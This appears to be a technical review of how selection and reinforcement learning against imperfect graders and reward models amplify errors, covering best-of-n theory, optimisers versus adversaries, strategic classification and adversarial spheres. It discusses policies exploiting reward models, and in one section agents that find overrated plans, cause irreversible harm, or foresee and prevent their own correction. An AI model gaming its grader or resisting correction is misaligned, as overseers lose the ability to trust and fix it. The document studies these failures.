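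The proposed remedy leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion earns a reward every time. Leaving out about half raised the stronger judge's average mark over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on the medical questions, and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on the science questions. It barely changed the peak mark on the medical questions, so most of the benefit there came from a slower decline. Leaving out 60 per cent made the medical result slightly worse than leaving out nothing. A rival method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best distinguish a model's answers from one another, also did worse than no intervention. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrates the pressure on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

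The test questions came from a different source than the training questions, so there was a distributional shift from the first step. That shift alone cannot explain the decline after step 240, because the test questions stayed the same while the policy changed. But the stronger judge scored only the answers to test questions, so it is unknown whether answers to questions from the training source also got worse.

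## Whether selection can cause failure among familiar inputs

In the rubric experiment, the policy kept changing and the test questions came from a new source, so the results cannot show what selection does when everything stays familiar. A simpler procedure keeps the questions, the policy and the grader fixed. The policy, a language model, drafts answers to a question until the grader passes one.

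### Redrawing until an answer passes

Suppose the grader passes 95 per cent of right answers and 1 per cent of wrong ones, and that engineers measured both rates on this model's drafts for these questions. If 200 of 1,000 drafts are right, the grader passes 190 of them and 8 of the 800 wrong ones, so about 4 per cent of the 198 answers it accepts are wrong.

On a harder set of questions, only 2 per cent of 1,000 drafts are right. The grader passes 19 of the 20 right drafts and about 10 of the 980 wrong ones, so 34 per cent of the drafts it passes are wrong. Its overall error rate has nevertheless fallen from 1.8 to 1.1 per cent, because it errs less often on wrong drafts than on right ones and more of the drafts are now wrong.

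Moving to harder questions is a distributional shift, but the 34 per cent does not depend on it. If the engineers had developed and tested the grader on the hard questions alone and found the same two pass rates, a third of the accepted answers would still have been wrong.

Redrawing discards the drafts that fail and makes every passing draft more likely by the same factor, 1 divided by the share of drafts that pass. This factor is the density ratio of an accepted answer. It is about 5 on the easier questions and 35 on the harder ones. On the harder questions, false passes make up 0.98 per cent of all drafts, so they make up 35 times as much, or 34 per cent, of accepted answers.

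An accepted answer is therefore no more unusual than a first draft that happens to pass, and 34 per cent of those would be wrong too. Redrawing until the grader accepts an answer introduces no new kind of mistake, and it greatly reduces errors, since 98 per cent of answers would be wrong without the grader. The result is a failure only by comparison with the low error rate that the grader's 1 per cent figure seemed to imply.

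More attempts at the same question do not make accepted answers any less reliable. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a closely related procedure, which makes N drafts, picks at random among those that pass, and gives up if none does. Let p be the share of drafts that are right, t the pass rate for right drafts and f the pass rate for wrong ones. The share of all drafts that pass is s = tp + f(1 − p), and

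chance of a right answer = (tp / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The first factor is the share of passing drafts that are right, and the second is the chance that at least one draft passes. On the hard questions, the chance of a right answer is 17 per cent with 10 drafts and 62 per cent with 100, and it can never exceed 66 per cent. The chance that at least one draft is right keeps rising towards 100 per cent, but the grader cannot distinguish that draft from the wrong drafts that pass. The formula assumes that drafts for the same question are independent.

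Suppose instead that half the questions are easy and half are hard. Then 8 per cent of the answers accepted on the first draft are wrong, compared with 29 per cent of those accepted on the twentieth, because by then 97 per cent of the unanswered questions are hard. The procedure has shifted the mix of questions as well as the mix of answers. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) recommends diagnosing these two kinds of mismatch separately, since they have different causes and remedies.

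### Code that passes weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the same effects on computer programs. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks in which each task has a few human-written tests. They used these tests as the grader and counted a program as right only if it also passed a much longer test suite that other researchers had later built for the same task. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval, and 50 on MBPP.

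One task was to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also rounded each number down to a whole number. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed. It is an ordinary program, and it fails on lists that any user might supply.

Programs that passed the tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from a weaker model. Some models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90 per cent of passing programs were correct.

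Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best number of attempts by giving a correct program a value of 1 and subtracting a penalty for a false pass. With a penalty of 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even with no penalty for making more attempts. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

They attribute this to the mix of easy and hard tasks. In a simplified version with figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 58 per cent of tasks are easy, and the model gets 87 per cent of its attempts right on these and 13 per cent on the hard ones. The tests pass every right program and a quarter of wrong ones. Of the programs accepted on the first attempt, 16 per cent are wrong. This rises to 42 per cent on the second attempt and 58 per cent on the third, because by then nearly all the tasks still without an accepted program are hard.

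These experiments are good evidence that selection can go wrong even when the grader is given nothing unlike its training data, because this grader had no training data. It was a fixed set of tests for exactly the tasks it was used on. If the programs were unlike anything the test writers had in mind, that was a gap in the tests, and it would have been true of even the first incorrect program to pass.

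Iyengar extended this work in October 2026, using published outputs from 26 models and six kinds of grader. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests rises with the model's ability, from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, although they found false passes to be more common among weaker models. Iyengar divides false passes by all wrong programs, while the earlier paper divides them by all passing programs. Suppose a weak model is right 5 per cent of the time and a strong one 85 per cent, and the tests pass every right program. If wrong programs pass at Iyengar's rates of 1.5 per cent for the weak model and 31 per cent for the strong one, 22 per cent of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong but only 5 per cent of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer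 wrong programs.

A grader's pass rates therefore depend on both the grader and the source of the answers, so changing the model that writes the answers can change them. For graders that give a score, part of this effect depends on where engineers set the pass mark. Iyengar compared wrong answers to maths problems from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter one. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models passed more of the larger model's wrong answers. When he set a separate pass mark for each Llama model, so that 90 per cent of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 reward models passed more of the larger model's wrong answers.

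Adding a second grader helps less when the two graders share mistakes, as real graders often do. In the redrawing example, requiring an answer to pass two graders with the same rates and independent mistakes would cut the share of wrong answers on the hard questions from 34 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But when Iyengar examined eight language models judging 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems, a third of the answers were each accepted by at least six of the models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one barely changed overall success. It raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent, and of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent.

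Extra verdicts raise the limit on success only if they increase the acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. They did so on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where nine verdicts added 4.8 percentage points with 64 drafts. The benefit of more checking thus depends on whether most judges reject a typical wrong answer, which engineers have to measure for each kind of question.

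### A bound on error after selection

Redrawing is one way to select, and there is a general limit on how much error any selection can add. Let p(y) be the probability of an output y before selection and q(y) its probability afterwards, so that its density ratio is w = q/p. Let d be the size of the grader's error on y, meaning the gap between its score and the true value. Write E_p for an average over outputs before selection and E_q for an average afterwards. Then

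E_q[d] = E_p[w · d] ≤ √( E_p[w²] · E_p[d²] ).

The equality uses the same reweighting that converts the error rate in training into the error rate in use. The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. To prove it, note that for any positive number t, the quantity tw² + d²/t − 2wd is a perfect square, so it is never negative, and hence 2wd ≤ tw² + d²/t. Averaging both sides and choosing t = √(E_p[d²]/E_p[w²]) gives the result.

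The mean squared density ratio, E_p[w²], measures how sharply selection concentrates on some outputs. It is 1 when there is no selection. It also equals the average density ratio of the outputs that selection returns, so for redrawing it is 5 on the easier questions and 35 on the harder ones. For best-of-n without ties it is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. The mean squared error, E_p[d²], measures how good the grader is before anyone selects with it. If every mistake counts as 1, it is the ordinary error rate. Neither factor requires the selected outputs to be new.

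For the hard questions, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is √(34.7 × 0.0108), or 61 per cent, and the actual figure is 34 per cent. The bound would be exact only if selection favoured each output in proportion to the grader's error on it. Redrawing favours right and wrong answers equally as long as they pass, so it does less damage than the worst case. Multiplying the error rate by the largest density ratio gives a tighter bound here, 37 per cent. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is more useful when a few outputs have very large ratios but selection rarely returns them.

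### Best-of-n with an imperfect reward model

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, built a theory of best-of-n on a bound of this kind. They assume that the reward model's mean squared error, ε², is known for responses from the base model. Best-of-n chooses among responses from the same base model, so the error is measured on the distribution that the candidates come from.

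They compare best-of-n with some better policy that one would like to match. Regret is the average true value of that policy's responses minus the average true value of the responses best-of-n picks. Let R be the highest possible reward, and let C be the better policy's mean squared density ratio relative to the base model, which they call coverage. Once n is large enough compared with C, and up to a constant factor,

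regret ≤ R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √(n · ε²).

The term with n in the denominator is the loss from drawing too few responses. If good responses are rare in the base model, a small batch may not contain one. The term √(n · ε²) is the loss from the reward model's errors, and it grows with n because best-of-n can make any response up to n times more likely than it is under the base model.

If we drop the constant and the logarithm and set R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.27 at n = 50, falls to its minimum of 0.19 near n = 160, and rises to 0.33 at n = 1,000. At n = 10,000 it exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee.

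Huang and colleagues also prove that for any n above a small minimum, there are cases where the regret is about as large as √(n · ε²), ignoring logarithms. This second result is needed because a rising upper bound does not prove that performance falls. Their construction uses responses that are improbable under the base model and that the reward model overrates. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but the reward model gives it the top score of 1, and scores everything else correctly and lower. The reward model's mean squared error is then 1 in 10,000, so ε is 0.01. Best-of-n picks the worthless response whenever it appears among the drafts, which happens 1 per cent of the time with 100 drafts, 63 per cent with 10,000, and 99 per cent with 50,000.

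This is worse than the result of redrawing. At 50,000 drafts, best-of-n almost always returns a worthless response, whereas picking a draft at random almost never would. The difference comes from the density ratios. Redrawing treats all passing answers alike, so the ratio never exceeds 35, however long it continues. Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring draft, and the ratio for that response can keep growing until the procedure always returns it.

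Even with the best possible n, the worst-case regret of best-of-n shrinks in proportion to ε to the power 2/3, while the best achievable regret shrinks in proportion to ε. Making ε 1,000 times smaller would therefore reduce the worst-case regret of best-of-n only by a factor of 100.

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that they call inference-time pessimism. It gives each response a density ratio of

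w(y) = max(0, (score − λ) / β),

where engineers choose β and the program sets the cutoff λ so that the ratios average 1. Responses below the cutoff are never returned, and above it the ratio grows in a straight line with the score. The program estimates λ from a batch of drafts, then goes through drafts one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to w, and returns the first it accepts. Drawing more drafts only brings it closer to the same target distribution. With a top score of 1 and β = 0.01, no ratio can exceed about 100, so the worthless response in the example would come out at most about 1 per cent of the time, even with a million drafts.

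This rule exactly maximises the average score minus β/2 times the amount by which the mean squared density ratio exceeds 1. It therefore penalises the factor that multiplies the grader's error in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. With the right β, its regret is at most a constant times √(C · ε²), which matches the best that any method can guarantee. With a KL penalty, density ratios grow exponentially with the score, and in some cases no choice of β achieves the same guarantee.

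The experiments only partly support the theory. With a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-8,192 made Phi-3-Mini 5.6 per cent less accurate on primary-school maths problems than it was without selection, while the pessimistic method left its accuracy about the same. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, best-of-8,192 improved accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the pessimistic method improved it by 12.4 per cent. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison favoured the pessimistic method because Huang and colleagues tuned β but held n fixed. They also used existing open reward models, which had presumably learned from other systems' text. Unfamiliar inputs, which the theorem excludes, may therefore partly explain the drop in accuracy with the smaller reward model.

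A year later, one of the same authors partly withdrew the case against best-of-n. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) replaced average true value with win rate, which is how often a judge would prefer the selected response to an ordinary one. They also replaced squared error with how often the reward model and the true value disagree about which of two responses is better. A measure that depends only on order suits best-of-n better, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

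By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method, up to a logarithmic factor. The cases that made it look poor involved a few rare responses of very high value. Missing them greatly lowers the average value but hardly affects how often one response beats another. Which result applies depends on whether the designers care about rare excellent answers or about usually giving the better one.

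The two papers agree about large n. Sriraman and Block bound the damage by n times the disagreement rate, up to a logarithmic factor. As a remedy, they propose drawing a batch of responses, ranking them by score, and returning one at random from the top fraction 1/M, with M fixed in advance. This is a quantiliser with q = 1/M, so drawing more responses cannot make the guarantee worse.

### The case for blaming distributional shift

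Fluri and colleagues argue in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that a reward model with low error can still lead to a policy with high regret, mainly because of the distributional shift during policy optimisation. They prove that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, however low, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. They also prove that similar problems remain when the policy is penalised for moving away from a reference policy.

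A small example shows how both theorems can be true. If every possible output makes up at least one in 10,000 of the data, and the average error is one in a million, then the error on any single output is at most 0.01, and no policy can exploit it much. But if the engineers accept an average error of 1 per cent, the reward model can be completely wrong about an output that makes up less than 1 per cent of the data. A policy that produces only that output will then perform terribly, even though the output is within the data distribution.

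If shift is defined by frequency, Fluri and colleagues are right, and every example above involves a shift. But every successful selection involves one too, including redrawing on the easier questions, where 96 per cent of accepted answers are right.

The claim says more if one separates outputs that selection makes more common from outputs it reaches for the first time. A lemma in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) splits the effect of a shift along similar lines, using a cap on the density ratio and a remainder. A simple version for errors between 0 and 1 is

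error in use ≤ C · (error in training) + κ(C),

where C is now the cap and κ(C) is the share of outputs in use whose density ratio exceeds it. Outputs with zero probability in training always fall into κ, whatever the cap.

When redrawing on the hard questions, a cap of 35 leaves no excess, so κ is zero and the error measured on ordinary drafts accounts for the whole risk. The same is true of best-of-n with a cap of n. For the school in Lisbon, κ is 1 at any cap, because all the answers are in a language the grader never saw. Reinforcement learning can fall in between. The policy that behaves normally 99 per cent of the time and otherwise writes one extremely improbable text has a κ of 1 per cent even with a cap in the billions. All four cases are shifts, but the engineers could have worked out the risk from a test on ordinary outputs only in the first two.

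The remedies also differ. In the redrawing example, cutting the pass rate for wrong answers from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 34 to 5 per cent, and the engineers could achieve this with more marked drafts from the same model. More English answers would not bring the same improvement for the Portuguese ones.

There is some evidence that reweighting matters in reinforcement learning too. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimisation as a distributional shift and corrects for it by retraining the reward model as the policy changes. Each training example is weighted by its density ratio, so the reward model becomes more accurate on the kinds of text the policy now writes. The method significantly improved results on summarising and chatbot tasks. The retraining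 reused the old examples without adding new kinds of text, so at least part of the original problem lay within the support. But the method should not help where the reward model cannot tell a false pass from a right answer, because giving such examples more weight adds no information.

For language models, the support of the training distribution is a poor test of whether an input is new, because these models usually give every possible string some non-zero probability. It is more practical to ask whether the training examples were likely to include anything similar. The worthless response that makes up one in 10,000 drafts would probably appear about ten times in a training set of 100,000 drafts, where someone could have marked it down. In a training set of 1,000, it would probably not appear at all. Best-of-n with 50,000 drafts finds it either way. The distributions and the density ratio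 are the same in both cases, but with the larger training set the reward model misjudged a familiar response, while the smaller set probably contained nothing like it.

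## Whether an optimiser acts like an adversary

When best-of-n chooses from 50,000 drafts, it almost always returns the worthless response that the reward model overrates, although the procedure isn't designed to find the reward model's mistakes. An attacker who knew about the response would submit it too. People who work on AI alignment disagree about whether this makes an optimiser a kind of adversary.

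### Maxwell's case against the analogy

Sören Mind (2017) made the analogy early, in a comment on the website Arbital. Mind imagined an AI with a neural network that estimates how strongly a situation has the features people value. If the AI changes the situation to raise the estimate, Mind wrote, that is "just the standard problem of adversarial examples". This closely resembles an attacker altering a photograph to raise a classifier's score for "cat", since both the AI and the attacker are searching for an input that gives a network a high output.

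Maxwell rejects the analogy because an adversary searches for a model's errors, whereas an optimiser searches for a high score and finds errors only incidentally.

The attack he sketches requires a second source of information about the right answers. Suppose a model is 99 per cent accurate, an attacker has another that is 99.9 per cent accurate, and their mistakes are unrelated. The attacker looks for inputs on which the two models disagree. The first model alone is wrong on about 1 per cent of inputs, and the second alone on about 0.1 per cent, so about 10 in every 11 disagreements are mistakes by the first. A program that only maximises the first model's score has no second source, so it has no way to distinguish that model's mistakes from its correct answers.

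Maxwell also considers adversarial examples an unusually harsh test. In his proposed contest, an attack corresponds to restricting the program to two inputs, one of which somebody chose by inspecting the program for weaknesses, and he thinks this rarely happens in the real world. He suggests that a wide choice of actions, which some people blame for Goodhart's law, can make the law easier for an optimiser to overcome, because it can pick an action that people have already labelled as good.

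Whether this works depends on how the program chooses. Suppose the true values of possible actions follow a standard normal distribution, and people have accurately labelled 100 of them. The best of these is worth about 2.5 on average. The program also has estimates for a million unlabelled actions, with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 3. The highest estimate will be about 15, but that action will be worth only about a tenth as much on average, or 1.5. A program that takes the highest estimate therefore does worse with the extra options than without them, while one that allows for the errors takes the best labelled action.

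Maxwell concedes that the best labelled action may be unavailable, since what people want done depends on the circumstances.

### What a search for high scores selects

The main objection to calling an optimiser's errors incidental is that a score is the true value plus an error, so maximising the score favours options whose value it overestimates, whether or not anyone intends this.

To see how strong this effect is, let value and error be independent and normal, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_E. An optimiser picks the draft with the highest score. An adversary who knows the true values picks the draft that the grader overrates most. On average,

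optimiser's error / adversary's error = σ_E / √(σ_V² + σ_E²).

This ratio equals the correlation between score and error, regardless of the number of drafts. If the errors vary a tenth as much as the values, the optimiser's draft has 10 per cent as much error as the adversary's. The figure rises to 71 per cent if they vary equally and 89 per cent if the errors vary twice as much.

Unlike the adversary, the optimiser also gains value. If value and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts, which the optimiser picks, has an average error of 1.8 and an average value of 1.8. The most overrated draft, which the adversary picks, has an average error of 2.5 and an average value of zero.

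An optimiser's errors can thus fairly be called "incidental" when the grader is accurate, but not when the errors vary more than the values. The distinction depends on whether error or value contributes more to the highest scores, which the standard deviations do not always show. If the errors have a heavy tail and the values do not, the highest scores consist almost entirely of error, and the optimiser chooses nearly the same drafts as the adversary.

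### Training against a helper

The calculation covers a choice among finished drafts, but training also changes the system that writes them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research non-profit FAR.AI, points out that most plans for aligning an AI use one learned system, the helper (such as a reward model), to train or check another, the main system. If training favours whatever the helper scores highly, it rewards the main system for fooling the helper, and exploitation becomes "part of the training objective". The main system need not intend this, and the article accepts that the "adversary" may be a fairly stupid process such as gradient descent.

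The article separates the incentive to exploit a helper from the ability to do so. Ability depends on computing power and on the information available to the main system. That system may have information only about the sort of test it will face (black box), be able to query the helper (grey box), or have the helper's weights and source code (white box). The article rates the incentive as high and the ability as medium for reinforcement learning on a reward model. It rates the incentive as low for imitation learning, because training rewards only matching the demonstrations. These ratings are based on the writers' judgement rather than on measurements.

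Tools that only audit a system get a medium rating for incentive, because developers react to what the tools report. If developers abandon a training run that looks bad and start another, they are selecting for systems that pass. For example, a developer who trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best audit result is using best-of-20 selection against the audit.

An optimiser is an adversary when it can gain only at another system's expense. In FAR.AI's article, the writers describe a program they trained to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The program used less than 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute and won 97 per cent of its games. One player's win in Go is the other's loss, so maximising the score means looking for the opponent's mistakes. A system trained against a grader can also earn a high score by giving a good answer, which requires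 no mistake by the grader. FAR.AI's argument shows that training will reward an exploit if the main system finds one, but not that exploits are easier to find than good answers.

### Agents that search through plans

Developers can correct a reward model after a policy exploits it, as long as the exploit does little damage the first time. This safeguard is weaker against an agent that can predict the results of plans it has never tried. Such an agent might find a plan that the reward model wrongly rates as excellent, carry it out once, and cause irreversible harm before anyone could correct the rating. It might also foresee the correction and act to prevent it.

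In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, a forum post from 2022, Alex Turner and Garrett Baker trace this danger to designing agents that seek high ratings from a grader. They compare two children. One cares about working hard, and the other cares only about plans that his mother would rate as hard work. At first both behave well. As the second child grows cleverer, he learns what sways his mother's ratings and chooses plans that exploit it. Turner and Baker doubt that any grader could withstand an agent that searches all possible plans for the highest rating. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner likewise argues that an AI aligned to a grader has a reason to search for cases where the grader's rating is too high. He wants designers to build agents that care about the outcome itself, as the first child does.

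One commenter explained why a sensible agent would not search every plan. An agent that only predicts what each plan would do will eventually rate a misleading plan highly. If it also predicts the results of its method for choosing plans, it can foresee that an exhaustive search will find plans that fool it, and reject that method. Turner added that he considers at most three plans in most planning sessions, and that planning depends mostly on the habits of thought that suggest them.

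Wei Dai, another commenter, asked whether such an agent is still maximising over the plans it has not ruled out. He noted that people do not search every plan either, yet they often talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might need to search as much as a society does, and would then come across as many dangerous ideas. He also expected an AI that searched less to lose in economic competition with one that searched more. Turner expected the opposite, because an agent that searches exhaustively wastes effort defending itself against its own findings. He granted that a careful agent might still hit on a misleading plan, but said it would try to avoid such plans, while an agent devoted to ratings would seek them out.

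A third participant proposed that agents choose plans at random, with higher-rated plans more likely to be chosen, because always taking the highest of many uncertain estimates favours plans that are overrated by error. Dai replied that this changes little when one plan looks far better than the rest. Under the usual formula, where a plan's weight is e raised to its score, a plan that scores 10 points above the only alternative is chosen 99.995 per cent of the time.

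Turner is right that the number of plans an agent compares matters, and that choosing among three applies little pressure. But the three plans come from habits that training produced, and if training favoured habits that led to high ratings, much of the search took place before the agent began to plan. The agent also judges errors by its own values, which may differ from its trainers'. An agent that values diamonds will try not to fool itself about diamonds. But if its trainers accidentally rewarded it for pictures of diamonds as well, it has no reason to avoid a plan to print pictures, even though the trainers would consider that a mistake. The debate produced no experiments, and the answer probably depends on how closely training can match an agent's goals to its designers'.

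### People who adapt to a classifier

Dai compared the problem to that of charitable funders, who choose among proposals, some of which may be designed to exploit them. He noted that nobody calls grant-making doomed for this reason, and that funders try to make their evaluations harder to fool. Turner agreed that this is sensible because such applicants already exist, but saw no reason to build an AI that behaves like one.

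Applicants of this kind fall between adversaries and optimisers. They study the rule used to judge them, as an adversary would, but like an optimiser they want a favourable result and do not care whether it is a mistake. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, which is a good predictor of success. Parents who know the rule can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

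Hardt and colleagues model the situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives every set of features either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant starts with features x and may change them to y at a cost of c(x, y), choosing y to maximise

f(y) − c(x, y).

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that the verdict on the changed features is the right verdict for the original ones.

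Suppose a book costs 0.04 and the school wants families who started with at least 100. If it publishes a threshold of 100, every family with 51 to 99 books will buy enough to get in. If it publishes a threshold of 149, a family with 100 books can reach it for 1.96, while a family with 99 would have to pay 2 and so doesn't try. The school now admits exactly the families it wants, but some of them may have to buy up to 49 useless books.

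In this example, each state has a price that does not depend on how the family reached it. For costs of this kind, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, they prove that even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, under another standard assumption of complexity theory, that no efficient method can in general find even a local optimum, which is a classifier that no small change would improve.

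Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer loses revenue by removing a link but loses almost nothing by adding words. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the spammers changed their posts only a little and the assumed losses were partly wrong. A program calculated the spammers' best response to each classifier, so the experiment does not show how real spammers would adapt.

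They also explain why a model of pure conflict fits this problem badly. Earlier work on adversaries had used zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but both sides gain when a good college admits a good student. Their own model is limited in a different way, because Jury tries to classify people as they were before they adapted, so no change they make in response can count as an improvement.

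Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, remove this limitation. They consider a company that screens programmers partly by their contributions to open-source software. If skilled people merely tend to contribute more, an applicant who contributes more to get the job is no better at it. If contributing builds skill, the same behaviour makes the applicant better. Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a classifier causes as

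average true quality after people adapt − average true quality before.

They say a classifier incentivises improvement if this difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. Because the definition uses an average, a few people who improve a lot can outweigh many who game the rule.

A classifier can lead people to improve even if it uses only a feature that has no effect on quality. One of their examples has three quantities, which could stand for practice, skill and a test score. Practice raises skill, and skill raises the score, but a higher score does not raise skill. The classifier uses only the score. If raising the score is easier for people who also practise, applicants will practise and their skill will rise.

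For an agent that can choose how to raise its score, the balance between value and error therefore depends on how much effort it takes to increase each. The pupil who queries the science grader from home adds technical vocabulary because that is quicker than doing the reading. If the grader ignored vocabulary, reading might become the easier way to pass. This also qualifies Maxwell's claim about a wide choice of actions, since a new action may make it easier either to do well or to cheat.

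It is hard to know in advance which actions cause improvement. Miller and colleagues prove that a method for designing classifiers that cause improvement would also reveal cause and effect. For example, the method could be used to find out which of two linked quantities, A and B, causes the other, by looking for a classifier that makes B increase when people can change only A. Such a classifier exists if A causes B, provided that some change to A increases B on average, but not if B causes A. Records of past cases are usually not enough to settle such questions. For instance, a developer who notices that good answers tend to be long still does not know whether making an answer longer makes it better.

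### Aim, knowledge and reach

The parties that present inputs to a grader can differ in their objectives, their information about the grader and the inputs they can produce.

| | Aim | Knowledge of the grader | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random user | To get their own task done | None needed | The usual mix of inputs |
| Best-of-n | A high score | The scores of n drafts | Drafts from the base model, each at most n times likelier |
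| Reinforcement learning | A high score | Scores from many attempts | Whatever training can make likely, with no fixed limit on the density ratio |
| Person adapting to a classifier | Acceptance at low cost | The published rule, or guesses about it | Changes that are worth their cost |
| Informed adversary | An error that serves their purpose | Queries, or the weights and source code | Any input they can construct and submit |

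A random user who accepts the first draft almost never receives the worthless response with the top score. Best-of-n sampling returns it more often as n grows, and an adversary who knows about it and can submit text directly uses it every time.

Suppose the grader gives the same response a score of 0.7, the pass mark is 0.5, and half of all drafts score above 0.7. Best-of-100 will almost never return the response, because another draft will almost certainly score higher. The adversary needs only a passing score, so it can still use the response every time. An adversary can also exploit a false rejection, for example to get a rival's good answer thrown out, whereas an optimiser skips anything the grader underrates. Engineers who plan to use a grader for selection can therefore learn a lot by checking its highest-scoring outputs, but if they expect attackers, they have to look for errors at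 every score.

An adversary may also use an optimiser. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* describes electricity markets in which a program sets production and prices by a known optimisation method. The owner of a power plant can predict how the program will respond and schedule maintenance so that it sets prices profitable to the owner, even though it is optimising correctly. The energy company Enron did this legally.

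## Whether adversarial inputs lie outside the training distribution

An adversary who can submit any input does not have to choose a strange one. The attack Maxwell sketched, which compares two models, uses only ordinary inputs.

### Finding errors by comparing two models

In Maxwell's example, the first model is 99 per cent accurate, the second is 99.9 per cent accurate, and their mistakes are independent. Suppose both answer yes or no, and an attacker runs 100,000 ordinary inputs through them. The first model alone is wrong on 999 of them, the second alone is wrong on 99, and both are wrong on 1. The models therefore disagree on 1,098 inputs, and the first model is wrong on about 10 in 11 of those, which matches Maxwell's figure.

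All these inputs came from the training distribution, so they lie inside its support, and the search does not favour low-density inputs. An attacker who submits only disagreements makes each one about 91 times more common than in ordinary use. This change in frequency alone raises the first model's error rate from 1 to 91 per cent.

Real models rarely make independent mistakes. The ResNet models that D'Amour and colleagues trained classified about 76 per cent of test images correctly. If two of these models made mistakes independently, exactly one would be right on about 37 per cent of images, so their labels would differ at least that often. The two models they compared differed on 16 per cent.

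Shared mistakes do not lower the 10-in-11 figure. If the two models share no mistakes, the first is wrong on 1,000 of their 1,100 disagreements, which is exactly 10 in 11 and the lowest possible figure. If the first model also makes all 100 of the second model's mistakes, the two disagree on 900 inputs and the first is wrong on every one. But shared mistakes do limit how many errors the attacker can find, because the models agree on them. Comparing the two ResNet models would miss at least a third of each one's errors.

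The figure depends much more on the second model's accuracy. If both models are 99 per cent accurate, each is wrong in half of their disagreements, so the attacker needs another way to tell which model is wrong, such as asking a person.

This answers the question under Maxwell's broad definition of an adversarial example. Most research uses a narrower definition, in which an adversarial example is a slightly altered natural input, usually an image that the model classified correctly before the change. The altered image may lie outside the training distribution even though the original is ordinary.

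### Errors on two spheres

Testing whether adversarial inputs lie outside the training distribution requires knowing exactly what that distribution is, and nobody knows this for photographs. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses an invented distribution, made up of points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Every point on a sphere is equally likely, and the classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on.

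"Adversarial Spheres" describes a neural network trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres each point came from. It made no errors on 20 million test points. A search that moved only along the sphere it started on still found errors, although every candidate was inside the support of the training distribution and had the same density as any other point on that sphere. On the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was on average only 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

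Errors can be so rare and yet so close because of the geometry of high dimensions. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.045 for n = 500. Suppose all the errors lie in a cap around one pole, and the cap covers 1 per cent of the sphere. Its edge is then 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, a distance of only 0.10, and most of the sphere's surface is close to the equator. A cap is also the arrangement that keeps errors farthest from other points on average. So for any model,

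average distance to the nearest error ≤ about z/√n,

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate. An error rate of one in a million gives a limit of 0.21. Making the model 10,000 times more accurate therefore only doubles the limit.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, which was almost always right without having learned the rule. It classifies the spheres perfectly only if each of its 500 coefficients falls within a certain range. After training on a million points, 325 of the coefficients were outside that range. Their effects averaged out for nearly every point, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, too low for any random test to detect. When they started the same network from perfect coefficients and kept training it, errors appeared within 1,000 steps, because the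 average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose.

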